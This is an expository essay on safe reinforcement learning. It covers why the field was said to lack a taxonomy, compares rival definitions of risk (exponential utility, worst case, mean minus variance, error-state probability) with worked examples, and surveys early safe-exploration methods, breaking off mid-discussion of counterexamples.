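# Taxonomies of safe reinforcement learning: why the lack of an established one hampers research, and which have been proposed

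## Safe reinforcement learning and the complaint that it lacked a taxonomy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number that rates how well things are going, and it adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where the errors matter. They can break a robot or bankrupt a company, either while the agent is still learning or after people put the finished system to use. Work on such cases goes back at least to 1972 and developed in parallel among researchers studying risky decisions, optimisation under constraints and robot learning. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) complained that the field had no established taxonomy, meaning an agreed set of classes with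 stated rules for assigning items to them. Other researchers have since proposed several. It is harder to determine whether the lack of an established taxonomy ever did much damage.

### A helicopter that learns to hover

A helicopter is a useful running example because it is hard to fly and expensive to crash. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues trained a controller for a Yamaha R-50, an unmanned helicopter about 3.6 metres long. Fifty times a second, its navigation computer reported the *state*, twelve numbers that gave the helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The agent responded to each state with an *action*, a setting for four controls: two tilt the plane of the main rotor, one changes the main rotor's thrust, and one changes the tail rotor's thrust. The *reward* was zero for a perfect hover and negative otherwise,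 with a penalty that grew with the square of the helicopter's distance from the chosen hovering point, with its speed, and with the size of the control movements.

The rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state is its *policy*. For the R-50 it was a small neural network, and learning meant adjusting the network's weights. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a flight, usually with later rewards discounted:

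$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. Gusts of wind differ from flight to flight, so the same policy produces different returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest *expected return*, which is the average over possible flights. The quantity an algorithm tries to maximise is its *optimisation criterion*.

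Mathematicians call this arrangement a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a table of probabilities for the next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that once the present state and action are known, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. Real machines rarely satisfy this assumption. The R-50, for example, responds to its controls with a delay, so Ng and colleagues had to add three unobserved variables to their model.

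An agent starts without that table of probabilities, so it has to try actions and see what follows. The way it picks these actions is its *exploration process*. A common one, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. This is harmless in a board game, but for a helicopter an ε of 5 per cent means two or three random control settings every second. García and Fernández warn that such a strategy may crash the helicopter repeatedly.

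Ng and colleagues avoided this by keeping the learning agent off the real helicopter, which cost about $70,000. They recorded a human pilot flying it for several minutes, fitted a model to 339 seconds of the recording, and tested the model on another 140 seconds. The agent then practised in simulation, where a crash carried a penalty of 50,000 points but did no real damage. On its first real flight the learned policy kept the helicopter stable, and it hovered more steadily than a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed.

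Safety during training is distinct from safety after training. An agent can crash thousands of times in a simulator and then fly without fault. Conversely, if a human instructor takes the controls at every dangerous moment, training may pass without an accident but produce a policy that crashes without the instructor. According to García and Fernández, most methods that alter the optimisation criterion are designed mainly to produce a safe final policy, with little concern for accidents during training. They also point out that an agent with no outside knowledge has to enter a dangerous state before it can label that state as dangerous, so accident-free training requires some knowledge from a teacher, a recording or a model. Training in simulation shifts the risk to deployment, because policies heavily optimised in a simulator tend to exploit its simplifications and then perform worse on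 the real machine.

### Cost and the constrained criterion

Even a large penalty for crashing may not make the final policy safe, as some invented figures show. Suppose a bold policy earns −100 on a clean flight but crashes on one flight in a hundred, for a return of −50,000. Its expected return is 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × (−50,000), or −599. A cautious policy never crashes and earns −700, so the bold one ranks higher under the ordinary criterion. Raising the penalty above 60,100 points would reverse the choice, but someone who thinks in terms of crashes per hundred flights would arrive at that number only by working backwards.

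Many researchers therefore keep a second set of books. Alongside the reward they define a *cost*, a separate number that records unsafe events, for instance 1 when the helicopter crashes and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to maximise expected return subject to a limit on something else, and this is the *constrained criterion*. In its general form it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i(\pi) \le \alpha_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

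The symbol $\pi$ stands for a policy, each $h_i$ is a quantity that depends on the policy, and each $\alpha_i$ is the most that the designer will tolerate. Most often there is a single constraint, and $h$ is the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs and $d$ is the limit. If a crash costs 1 and ends the flight, and costs are not discounted, the expected total cost is simply the probability of a crash. A limit of 0.001 rules out the bold policy at once, whatever its return.

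The general formula does not specify the function $h_i$ or its limit. García and Fernández describe $h_i$ as a function related to the return, and several of their examples limit the return itself or its variance. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) allows any function of the policy and reviews seven common choices, most of them built on a separate cost. García and Fernández count having to choose the limit among the main drawbacks of the approach, since a badly chosen one can permit too much or too little. Also, a policy that meets a limit on an average can still crash in a particular episode.

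Constraints are one of three strands of work grouped under the name safe reinforcement learning. The second strand changes the objective to reflect risk, for example by preferring the policy with the highest worst-case return or by subtracting a measure of risk from the return. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published on risk-sensitive Markov decision processes in a management journal in 1972, long before most of the learning algorithms existed. The third strand keeps the objective but changes how the agent explores. Researchers may start the agent from a teacher's demonstrations, let it ask for help in unfamiliar states, or guide it with a running estimate of danger. Some of these techniques were not originally meant for safety. The winning entry in the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began its search from copies of error-free teacher policies, which sped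 up learning and, as a by-product, reduced crashes.

### The definition and the complaint of 2015

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning broadly, as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, during learning, deployment, or both. These combinations give nine kinds of problem. The definition includes both an agent that must never crash while it learns and one that may crash freely in training if it performs reasonably afterwards. Read literally, it is also too narrow for their own survey, because it covers only policies that maximise expected return, and the survey has a long section on methods that replace that objective. This is probably just loose drafting, but it shows how hard it was to define the limits of the field.

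They then write that safe reinforcement learning algorithms "suffer from the lack of an established taxonomy" in which to organise existing approaches. In the next sentence they offer their own categorisation as the remedy, with a main division between methods that change the optimisation criterion and methods that change exploration. They give no argument for the complaint at that point. An algorithm runs the same however it is classified, so any harm must fall on the people who look for algorithms, compare them or use them.

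Nine years later Wachi and colleagues still found that a systematic understanding of the field "remains difficult". They attribute this to the many ways to write a safety constraint and to how little work there is on how these relate to one another. They also note that surveys since 2015 had concentrated on methods, while new algorithms kept appearing under different mathematical formulations of the problem. By 2025 there was more agreement on at least one point, since *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the constrained criterion as the prevalent formalism of recent years. There were also enough surveys by then to need sorting, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) compares earlier ones, rating their coverage on a four-step scale from comprehensive to absent.

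### What a taxonomy sorts and how to judge it

Part of the trouble is that a taxonomy of safe reinforcement learning could sort several different things. It could sort *problems*, since keeping the helicopter's tilt below a limit at every instant is a different task from keeping the average number of crashes low. It could sort *methods*, such as learning from a teacher or adding a penalty to the reward. It could sort *guarantees*, separating algorithms that come with a proof that a limit will hold from those supported only by a few encouraging experiments. It could also sort *dangers*, which for a helicopter would include gusts, faulty sensors and a badly written reward. The surveys differ in which of these they sort. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one earlier survey that works with soft, probabilistic and hard constraints, and another that divides algorithms by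 whether the constraint applies to a running total or to each instant. Surveys can therefore put the same algorithm in different classes without any of them being wrong.

Computer security faced a similar muddle, and its older standards for judging a taxonomy can be borrowed. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) lists six characteristics of a satisfactory taxonomy: its categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. For safe reinforcement learning, these reduce to four tests.

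- Each item has one place. Computer security fails this test when a list contains both "virus" and "logic bomb", because a virus may carry a logic bomb.
- Every item has a place, preferably without a large class called "other".
- Two people who sort the same items independently put them in the same classes.
- The classes predict something useful, so that a person who knows only the class of an item can infer something that the rules for sorting did not already contain.

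The last test is the most demanding. In *The Role of Classification Structures in Reflecting and Building Theory*, Kwasnik expects a classification scheme to explain as well as describe. One of her examples is the periodic table, where chemists can predict much about how an element will react from its column. It is unclear whether any grouping of learning algorithms could support similar predictions. Howard and Longstaff themselves expect even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short in some respects, because it only approximates reality.

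The four tests leave out acceptance because it depends on the people in a field and cannot be judged from the scheme itself. However, the word "established" in the 2015 complaint refers to acceptance. A scheme could remain unused despite passing all four tests, or appear in every paper's introduction despite failing two.

A taxonomy can be a tree or a set of independent dimensions. In a tree, each answer leads to a narrower question. The first might be whether a method changes the objective or the exploration, and if it changes the exploration, the next might be whether it uses a teacher. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions in each of which an object has exactly one characteristic. Suppose a helicopter agent maximises return under a limit on crashes and also asks a human pilot for help in unfamiliar states. A tree that separates constraints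 from teachers at the top can classify the agent by only one of these features. Dimensions allow both to be recorded, with "expected cost" under constraint and "teacher" under exploration.

Trees are easier to remember and to print as a table of contents, which may be why survey writers like them. Dimensions suit a subject that is still changing. According to a summary of Kwasnik (1999) in *The role of classification in knowledge representation*, one advantage of facets, her term for such dimensions, is that they do not require complete knowledge of the material. But dimensions produce many combinations. Four dimensions with four values each make 256, most of them empty, and an empty combination may be an untried idea or an impossible one. Dimensions also do not make vague terms clearer. Howard and Longstaff examine a scheme that sorts security flaws by origin, time of introduction and location,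 and find it ambiguous because it relies on terms like "Trojan horse" that had no accepted definition.

### Three claims about harm

The complaint that the lack of a taxonomy hampers research combines at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

**Related work is hard to find.** The vocabulary provides some evidence for this. García and Fernández report three names in the literature for a single criterion that trades average return against variance, so a search for one name can miss papers that use the other two. Their bibliography covers management science, control engineering, simulation and robotics. They also cite two papers from 2012 which showed that a risk-sensitive problem of the kind Howard and Matheson studied is equivalent to a robust one, in which the agent prepares for the worst case. The two literatures had missed this link for forty years. But it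 was found without an established taxonomy, and a tree that puts risk-sensitive and worst-case methods on separate branches would hardly have helped. Better evidence would be a run of papers that solve an already solved problem without citing the solution.

**Results are hard to compare.** García and Fernández write that the many forms of risk in the literature make it difficult to design a benchmark problem, because methods with different safety objectives produce different safe policies. For example, a worst-case learning algorithm from 1994 and their own teacher-based method from 2012 lead to completely different policies that both count as safe. A taxonomy could help readers identify which results address the same question, though it could not reconcile different objectives. Howard and Longstaff wanted roughly the same help for security incidents, where organisations held plenty of records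 that nobody could combine because each used its own terms. The test of such a taxonomy is whether comparisons within a class are more consistent than comparisons across classes.

**Methods are hard to choose or to transfer.** García and Fernández say that which algorithm an engineer should try on a new helicopter depends on the domain and the type of risk. Knowing a method's class can sometimes be enough to rule it out. One family of methods lets the agent visit only states from which it can return to where it started. This suits a craft that cannot recover from a crash, but the algorithm must know or learn a model of the environment. An engineer who has no model, and no safe way to learn one, can therefore rule out the whole family without running anything. Wachi and colleagues say that a practitioner first chooses a formulation of the problem and only then looks for an algorithm that fits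 it, or develops a new one. If they are right, a catalogue of methods helps only those who already know how to state their problem. The claim that a taxonomy would help engineers choose and transfer methods would be stronger if a method's class predicted whether it would keep working on a different machine, and weaker if engineers still had to try everything.

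## Rival definitions of risk and the results that cannot be compared

The claim that results are hard to compare rests largely on the fact that researchers define "risk" differently. By 2005 they had at least four formulas for it, and a policy that is excellent under one can be reckless under another. Three of the formulas measure risk from the return, while the fourth measures it from the states the agent enters, whatever the return. Other definitions exist, such as one that treats safety as the ability to get back to the starting state.

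### Four formulas

The oldest of the four in work on Markov decision processes is exponential utility. Ronald Howard and James Matheson, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), maximised the "certain equivalent" of a policy's reward, which is the sure sum that a decision maker would accept in exchange for the gamble. In today's notation the criterion is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

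When $\beta$ is negative, the exponential magnifies low returns, so a few bad flights lower the score a lot. If $\beta$ is only slightly negative, the score is roughly $\mathbb{E}[R] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$, which is the expected return with a small penalty for variability. As $\beta$ approaches minus infinity, the score approaches the worst possible return.

One drawback of this criterion is that the best policy changes with time. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so an agent with a fixed $\beta$ takes more risks as the run goes on. García and Fernández add that the criterion is awkward for agents that learn without a model, which is why few researchers in reinforcement learning had used it.

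Authors also disagree about the sign of $\beta$. García and Fernández first say that a positive $\beta$ makes the agent cautious, but when they expand the formula above, they say that a negative one does. Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, measure costs instead of rewards, which reverses the sign, and put a minus sign in the exponent, which reverses it back. Copying a value of $\beta$ from one paper into another paper's formula can therefore make a cautious agent risk-seeking.

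Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" guide, and proposed the worst-case or minimax criterion:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{w \in \Omega_{\pi}} R(w)$$

Here $\Omega_{\pi}$ is the set of runs that can occur under policy $\pi$, and $R(w)$ is the return of run $w$. García and Fernández retell his example, a small problem with three states and two policies. The first policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, where γ is the discount factor, but its worst run returns only 44 + 2γ. The second policy's expected and worst-case returns are both 310 + 2γ. So for any γ, the first policy is better by 1 in expected return, and the second is better by 266 in the worst case.

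The criterion takes no account of how likely the worst run is, and Heger's learning algorithm makes this worse. It keeps an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of the worst return that can follow action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step it applies the rule:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

Because the algorithm takes a minimum, its estimate for an action can fall but never rise, so a single freak gust of wind can lower it permanently. Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a simulated cliff edge with random movements and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Heger also proposed a softer version that ignores outcomes whose probability is below a chosen threshold.

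"Worst case" has a second meaning in this literature. In a *robust* decision problem the designer does not know the transition probabilities exactly and prepares for the least favourable table of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R]$$

where $P$ is the set of tables that the designer considers possible. For a helicopter, Heger's criterion guards against the worst sequence of gusts, however rare. The robust one guards against having misjudged how often gusts occur, and still averages over flights.

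The third definition subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - k\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(R)$$

The criterion of mean return minus $k$ times the variance comes from Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing investments. It penalises unusually high returns as well as low ones. Suppose one policy always returns 10, and another returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. The second is never worse and has a mean of 11, but its variance is 9, so with $k = 0.2$ it scores 9.2 and ranks below the first, which scores 10. García and Fernández also object that variance can understate the risk of rare disasters, and they cite a proof that optimising the criterion is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is likely to work on every problem.

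Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, broke with all of this. They had in mind a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure rises too far. The return there is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to make the same number stand for an explosion that could kill people. They mark a set $\Phi$ of *error states*, which end the run, and define risk as the probability of ever reaching one:

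$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(\exists\, i:\; x_i \in \Phi \;\big|\; x_0 = x\big)$$

The agent then follows the constrained criterion, with a user-chosen limit $\omega$ on the risk $\rho^{\pi}$. The algorithm maximises $\xi V^{\pi} - \rho^{\pi}$, where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return and $\xi$ is a weight. It starts with $\xi = 0$, which yields roughly the safest policy available, and raises $\xi$ step by step until the risk crosses $\omega$.

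This definition has its own drawbacks. Someone has to specify which states are errors, and all errors count equally, so a scraped skid is as bad as an explosion. The agent also has to learn the probabilities, and *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) objects that this requires visiting error states repeatedly.

### Three invented policies

Three invented policies show how the definitions differ. Policy A always returns 10 and never enters an error state. Policy B returns 12 with probability 0.99 and otherwise crashes for a return of −100, so its mean return is 10.88. Policy C always returns 10.5 but always ends in an error state, which the designer forgot to penalize.

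| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 10.88 | 10.5 | B |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.001 | 10 | 10.82 | 10.5 | B |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 10 | 9.96 | 10.5 | C |
| Worst case | 10 | −100 | 10.5 | C |
| Return minus variance, k = 0.01 | 10 | 9.64 | 10.5 | C |
| Probability of an error state | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | A |

Each policy is the best under at least one criterion. The three risk measures that depend on the return all favour C once their parameters are cautious enough, because nothing in the return shows that C is unsafe. Only the error-state measure rules out C, and the policy it favours instead depends on how the user applies it. A user who wants the lowest possible risk gets A, while one who follows Geibel and Wysotzki and sets a threshold of 5 per cent gets B, because B's crash rate of 1 per cent is then acceptable.

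The parameters matter nearly as much as the formulas. Exponential utility switches from policy B to policy C at a $\beta$ of about −0.005, so two researchers who use this criterion with different values of $\beta$ can report different preferred policies. If a paper describes its agent only as "risk-sensitive", readers cannot predict which of the three policies the agent would learn.

### A grid world and a tank

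Geibel and Wysotzki built a small test problem to show the same conflict. An agent moves on a six-by-six grid, where the eleven squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal lies diagonally next to the bottom-left corner, and the other is in the opposite corner. Each move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and entering an error state ends the run. The discount factor of 0.9 gives the agent a reason to reach a goal quickly.

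Every policy here has the same worst case, since an unlucky series of slips can take any agent over the edge, for a return of 0. Heger's criterion therefore cannot distinguish a careful agent from one that heads straight for the edge. Variance is not much better. A policy of reaching the error states as fast as possible nearly always gets a return of 0, so its returns vary little, and Geibel and Wysotzki found that its variance is no higher than that of a policy of reaching the goals as fast as possible.

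The policy with the highest expected return scored 0.46 on average, but from two squares its chance of ending in an error state exceeded the chosen limit of 0.13. The safest policy scored 0.442 and stayed within the limit everywhere. From the square at column 3, row 3, it led to the distant goal even though the other goal was much closer. The full algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, with a policy between these two policies.

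The grid world is weaker evidence against the return-minus-variance criterion than it first seems, because the criterion also includes the mean return. An agent that rushes to the edge gives up nearly all its reward, so doing so would score best only with a very large $k$. The paper's second problem, a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column, is stronger evidence against the criterion. The agent sets the tank's outflow at each of sixteen steps. The reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow and a target of 0.8, while the tank's level should stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

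Always choosing an outflow of 0.8 gives a return of exactly 0, the best possible, on every run. It has the highest mean, the highest worst case and no variance. But the return doesn't depend on the level. With average inflows, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.74 in four steps, just under the limit. Given the specified spread of inflows, it will have passed the limit by then in roughly three runs out of ten. This is a plausible engineering example of policy C. Geibel and Wysotzki ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's risk-averse learning algorithm on the tank with many settings of its caution parameter, and it learned the constant outflow of 0.8 at every setting.

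That result doesn't rank the two algorithms. Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm fully met its own objective, since no policy has a less variable or a higher return. The same paper also contains a valid comparison, because both methods limit the same quantity. Li and colleagues had solved the tank problem in 2002 with a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability that the level leaves its range. With violations allowed in 10 per cent of runs, their solution had a total squared deviation from the target outflow of 0.048, against 0.020 for the learning agent.

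Even there, a shared definition of risk did not make the comparison fair. Li and colleagues fixed all sixteen outflows in advance, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's agent could react to the level in the tank. When Geibel and Wysotzki made their agent fix its outflows in advance too, it did worse than Li's solution at the 10 per cent limit, with 0.062, and slightly better at a 20 per cent limit, with 0.010 against 0.012. Comparing results therefore requires knowing both the measure of risk and what the agent may observe.

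These cases support García and Fernández's doubts about a common benchmark. They list about a dozen forms of risk in the methods they surveyed, and some of their labels cover more than one. Their comparison table uses "Var" both for methods concerned with the variance of the return and for Heger's worst-case method, although the two criteria can conflict. A benchmark could partly solve the problem by recording the full spread of returns, the worst run, and the number of error states entered, so that readers could apply their own definition. But each algorithm would still have optimised only one of these measures, and a poor score on another might show only that its designer had a different aim.

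### Two literatures with one problem

Rival definitions can also make related problems look unrelated. The clearest example is the link between risk-sensitive and robust problems, though Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved it only for certain versions of them.

His result concerns processes with a fixed number of steps and uses costs instead of rewards, so a careful agent minimises. On one side is exponential utility: minimise $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda C}]$, where $C$ is the total cost and $\lambda$ is positive. On the other is a robust problem in which an imaginary adversary chooses the transition probabilities $p$. The adversary may move away from the designer's own estimates $p_0$ but pays a penalty for doing so. When the cost of each step follows with certainty from the state and action, the first problem is equivalent to:

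$$\min_{\pi}\max_{p}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_i C_i\Big]-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid S_i)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid S_i)\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they agree. The adversary cannot assign any probability to a transition that is impossible under $p_0$. Two problems are "equivalent" here if they have the same states and, for all values of their parameters, the same best action in every state. A further theorem covers steps with random costs, provided that the risk-sensitive problem first evaluates each of these costs by the same exponential rule.

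Osogami prints the weight on the penalty as $\lambda$ (γ in his notation), but it should be $1/\lambda$. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) gives the reciprocal, and the figures for policy B agree with it. With returns in place of costs, the adversary minimises the sum of the expected return and the penalty. At $\beta = -0.01$, so that $\lambda = 0.01$, it does this by raising the chance of a crash from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. That lowers the expected return to 8.64 and incurs a penalty of 1.32. The sum is 9.96, which matches the exponential-utility score in the table.

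The theorem is narrower than its usual summary. García and Fernández report that exponential utility is equivalent to a robust problem "for maximizing the worst-case criterion", which a reader could easily take to mean Heger's criterion or a plain robust problem with a fixed set of models. In Osogami's version, every departure from the estimates is penalized, and when $\lambda$ is small the penalty is so large that the adversary hardly departs from them. The penalty vanishes and the worst run determines the result only as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

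Researchers had partly noticed the link in the forty years between Howard and Matheson's work and Osogami's. According to Chapman and Smith, control engineers in the late 1980s had already analysed how exponential-utility controllers for linear systems relate to a standard family of robust controllers. Osogami also cites earlier discussions in optimal control of the identity his proof uses. This earlier work, however, was in a neighbouring field and dealt with a different class of systems.

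The separation did have a practical drawback. Robust problems can be intractable when the transition probabilities are uncertain, and their solutions are often too conservative. Osogami points out that the robust problem in his most general theorem on exponential utility might not seem efficiently solvable, but someone who knows the link can solve it by ordinary dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step.

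He also found a second pair. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst tenth. If an agent applies CVaR afresh at every step with that fraction, its problem is equivalent to a robust one in which the adversary may make any transition up to ten times as likely as the designer believes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that a CVaR objective can also be read as expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget.

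*Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposed a new objective for cautious planning and related it to the worst case, exponential utility, percentiles and mean minus variance. Zhang and colleagues later extended Osogami's equivalence to a broad class of risk measures, with the standard robust problem as a special case, and used it to simplify an algorithm that learns from stored data. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses the same identity to train agents in simulators that do not quite match reality. A single number, in the role of $\lambda$, replaces the adversary, which avoids searching through possible models one by one.

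The error-state definition is also related to ordinary reward maximization. Geibel and Wysotzki show that if risk and return have the same discount factor, then for any fixed weight $\xi$ their method selects the same policies as ordinary reinforcement learning with an added penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. A weight of 0.64 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6. Their algorithm in effect finds the right penalty for a chosen level of risk, so the designer does not have to guess it. In the grid world, the version with discounted risk learned the same policy as the original.

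### Whether different hazards need different definitions

One could reply that the definitions differ because the hazards do. An investor's losses and gains are both money, so the spread of the return is a sensible measure of risk. A plant that could explode calls for a limit on the probability of an explosion, and a robot whose simulator is inaccurate needs protection against errors in the model. Geibel and Wysotzki likewise say their work addresses "a different class of problems" from methods based on the variability of the return. On this view, the field would be worse off if it settled on one definition.

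García and Fernández instead want a risk metric that applies to any dangerous task, and they suggest measuring how familiar the agent is with its current state. This could help a helicopter flying in unfamiliar conditions, but it would not help with the tank, where an agent familiar with every state could still let the tank overflow because its reward does not discourage this.

The reply is largely right, and it refutes the strongest form of the complaint, that the field needed one agreed meaning of risk. But it does not explain why researchers used different definitions for the same hazard. In both Gaskett's cliff and the grid world, an agent may slip over an edge, but one study measured danger by the worst return and the other by the probability of falling. The reply also does not address the contradictory signs of $\beta$ or the label "Var". If several definitions stay in use, readers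 need even more to know which one a paper uses, at what parameter values, and which other definitions are known to lead to the same policy.

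## The first attempts to sort safe exploration, 2008 to 2014

Most definitions of risk apply to a policy as a whole. They are less useful when an agent has to judge whether to try an unfamiliar action on a real machine before it knows the consequences. Between 2008 and 2012, three groups of researchers worked on this problem, which they called safe exploration, and each defined "dangerous" differently for an agent that is still learning.

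### Labels for a gas turbine

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, had industrial plants in mind, particularly gas turbines. More fuel gives a turbine more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage it. They call a transition, meaning a single step from one state to the next, *fatal* if its reward falls below a chosen threshold τ. They then label states by working backwards from fatal transitions:

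- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- It is *critical* if some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are *safe*.

Actions get similar labels, based on the worst outcome that can follow with positive probability. A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, and it leaves any critical state in a finite number of non-fatal steps. This classification of states is tidy because every state has exactly one label.

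Their test problem, a simplified turbine called BurnSim, shows why the labels have to look ahead. The state consists of the fuel level $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$. At each step the agent raises the fuel by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The new humming and the reward are:

$$h' = \max\Big(2f'h,\; \frac{f'}{5}\Big), \qquad r = 4f'^2 - \Big(\frac{h' - f'/5}{5}\Big)^2$$

where primes mark the values after the step. Any reward below −1 is fatal. Humming grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5, and the agent can lower the fuel only gradually. The formulas give different labels to three states with the same humming:

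| Fuel | Humming | Reward on arrival | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.11 | Safe | Even after one increase in fuel, the agent can still cut it in time |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.63 | Critical | Cutting the fuel now works, but waiting one step is too late |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.92 | Supercritical | A fatal transition follows within three steps, whatever the agent does |

The most dangerous of the three states has the highest reward.

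A learning agent doesn't know these formulas, so Hans and colleagues give it two aids. One is a *safety function*, which estimates the lowest reward the agent will see if it takes a given action and then plays safe. The other is a *backup policy*, which plays safe and takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state. An existing plant controller can do this job if it is safe. Otherwise the agent learns a backup policy from recorded data, using a rule that maximises the lowest single reward to come:

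$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'}\,\min\Big[R^{a}_{s,s'},\; \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\Big]$$

Exploration then proceeds by levels. The starting state has level 0. A state the agent discovers by trying a new action is one level above the previous state, while a state it discovers under the backup policy has the same level as the previous state. The agent tries every action it considers safe in all states of one level before moving to the next, so the explored area grows outwards from the start.

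In two experiments on BurnSim, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition. Policies learned from the collected data had an average reward between 1.132 and 1.166, compared with 1.166 for the best possible policy. In one experiment, the agent learned its backup policy from only 324 transitions recorded from a teacher. That policy was less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected some actions unnecessarily and explored less.

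BurnSim has only two variables and no randomness, which suits the labels well. In real wind, no policy can guarantee that a helicopter will never crash, so every state of flight would be supercritical and the labels would not distinguish between them. Hans and colleagues left random systems, errors in the safety function and systems with many variables for later work.

### The chance of getting home

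Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, allowed for chance from the start. They noticed that most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption no mistake is permanent, so an algorithm can explore by favouring states it has rarely visited. The assumption fails when a helicopter crashes and cannot take off again, or when a skier ends up in a valley with no lift.

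They therefore define safety as keeping a way back. The agent has a belief β, a probability distribution over the transition tables that might be true. It explores from a home state $s_0$ under an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a random recall time $T$. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if some homeward policy $\pi_r$ then gets the agent home with probability at least δ:

$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big] \ge \delta$$

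Here $P$ is a transition table drawn from the belief, $S_T$ is the state at recall, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches home and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.98, a helicopter would land safely 98 times in 100 if someone ended the experiment at a random moment.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, by translating 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about δ-safe policies. They also give counterexamples to three easier definitions of safety.

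**Lists of safe states.** The simplest idea is to mark certain states or actions as unsafe and forbid them, but their safety can depend on how often a policy uses them. In one counterexample, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other is certain to end in a trap because it keeps repeating a risky action. Suppose, for example, that a helicopter must fly through a gap to reach new terrain, with a 10 per cent chance of crashing on each passage. One round trip succeeds with probability 0.9², or 0.81, which meets a level of 0.8. Two round trips succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which does not.

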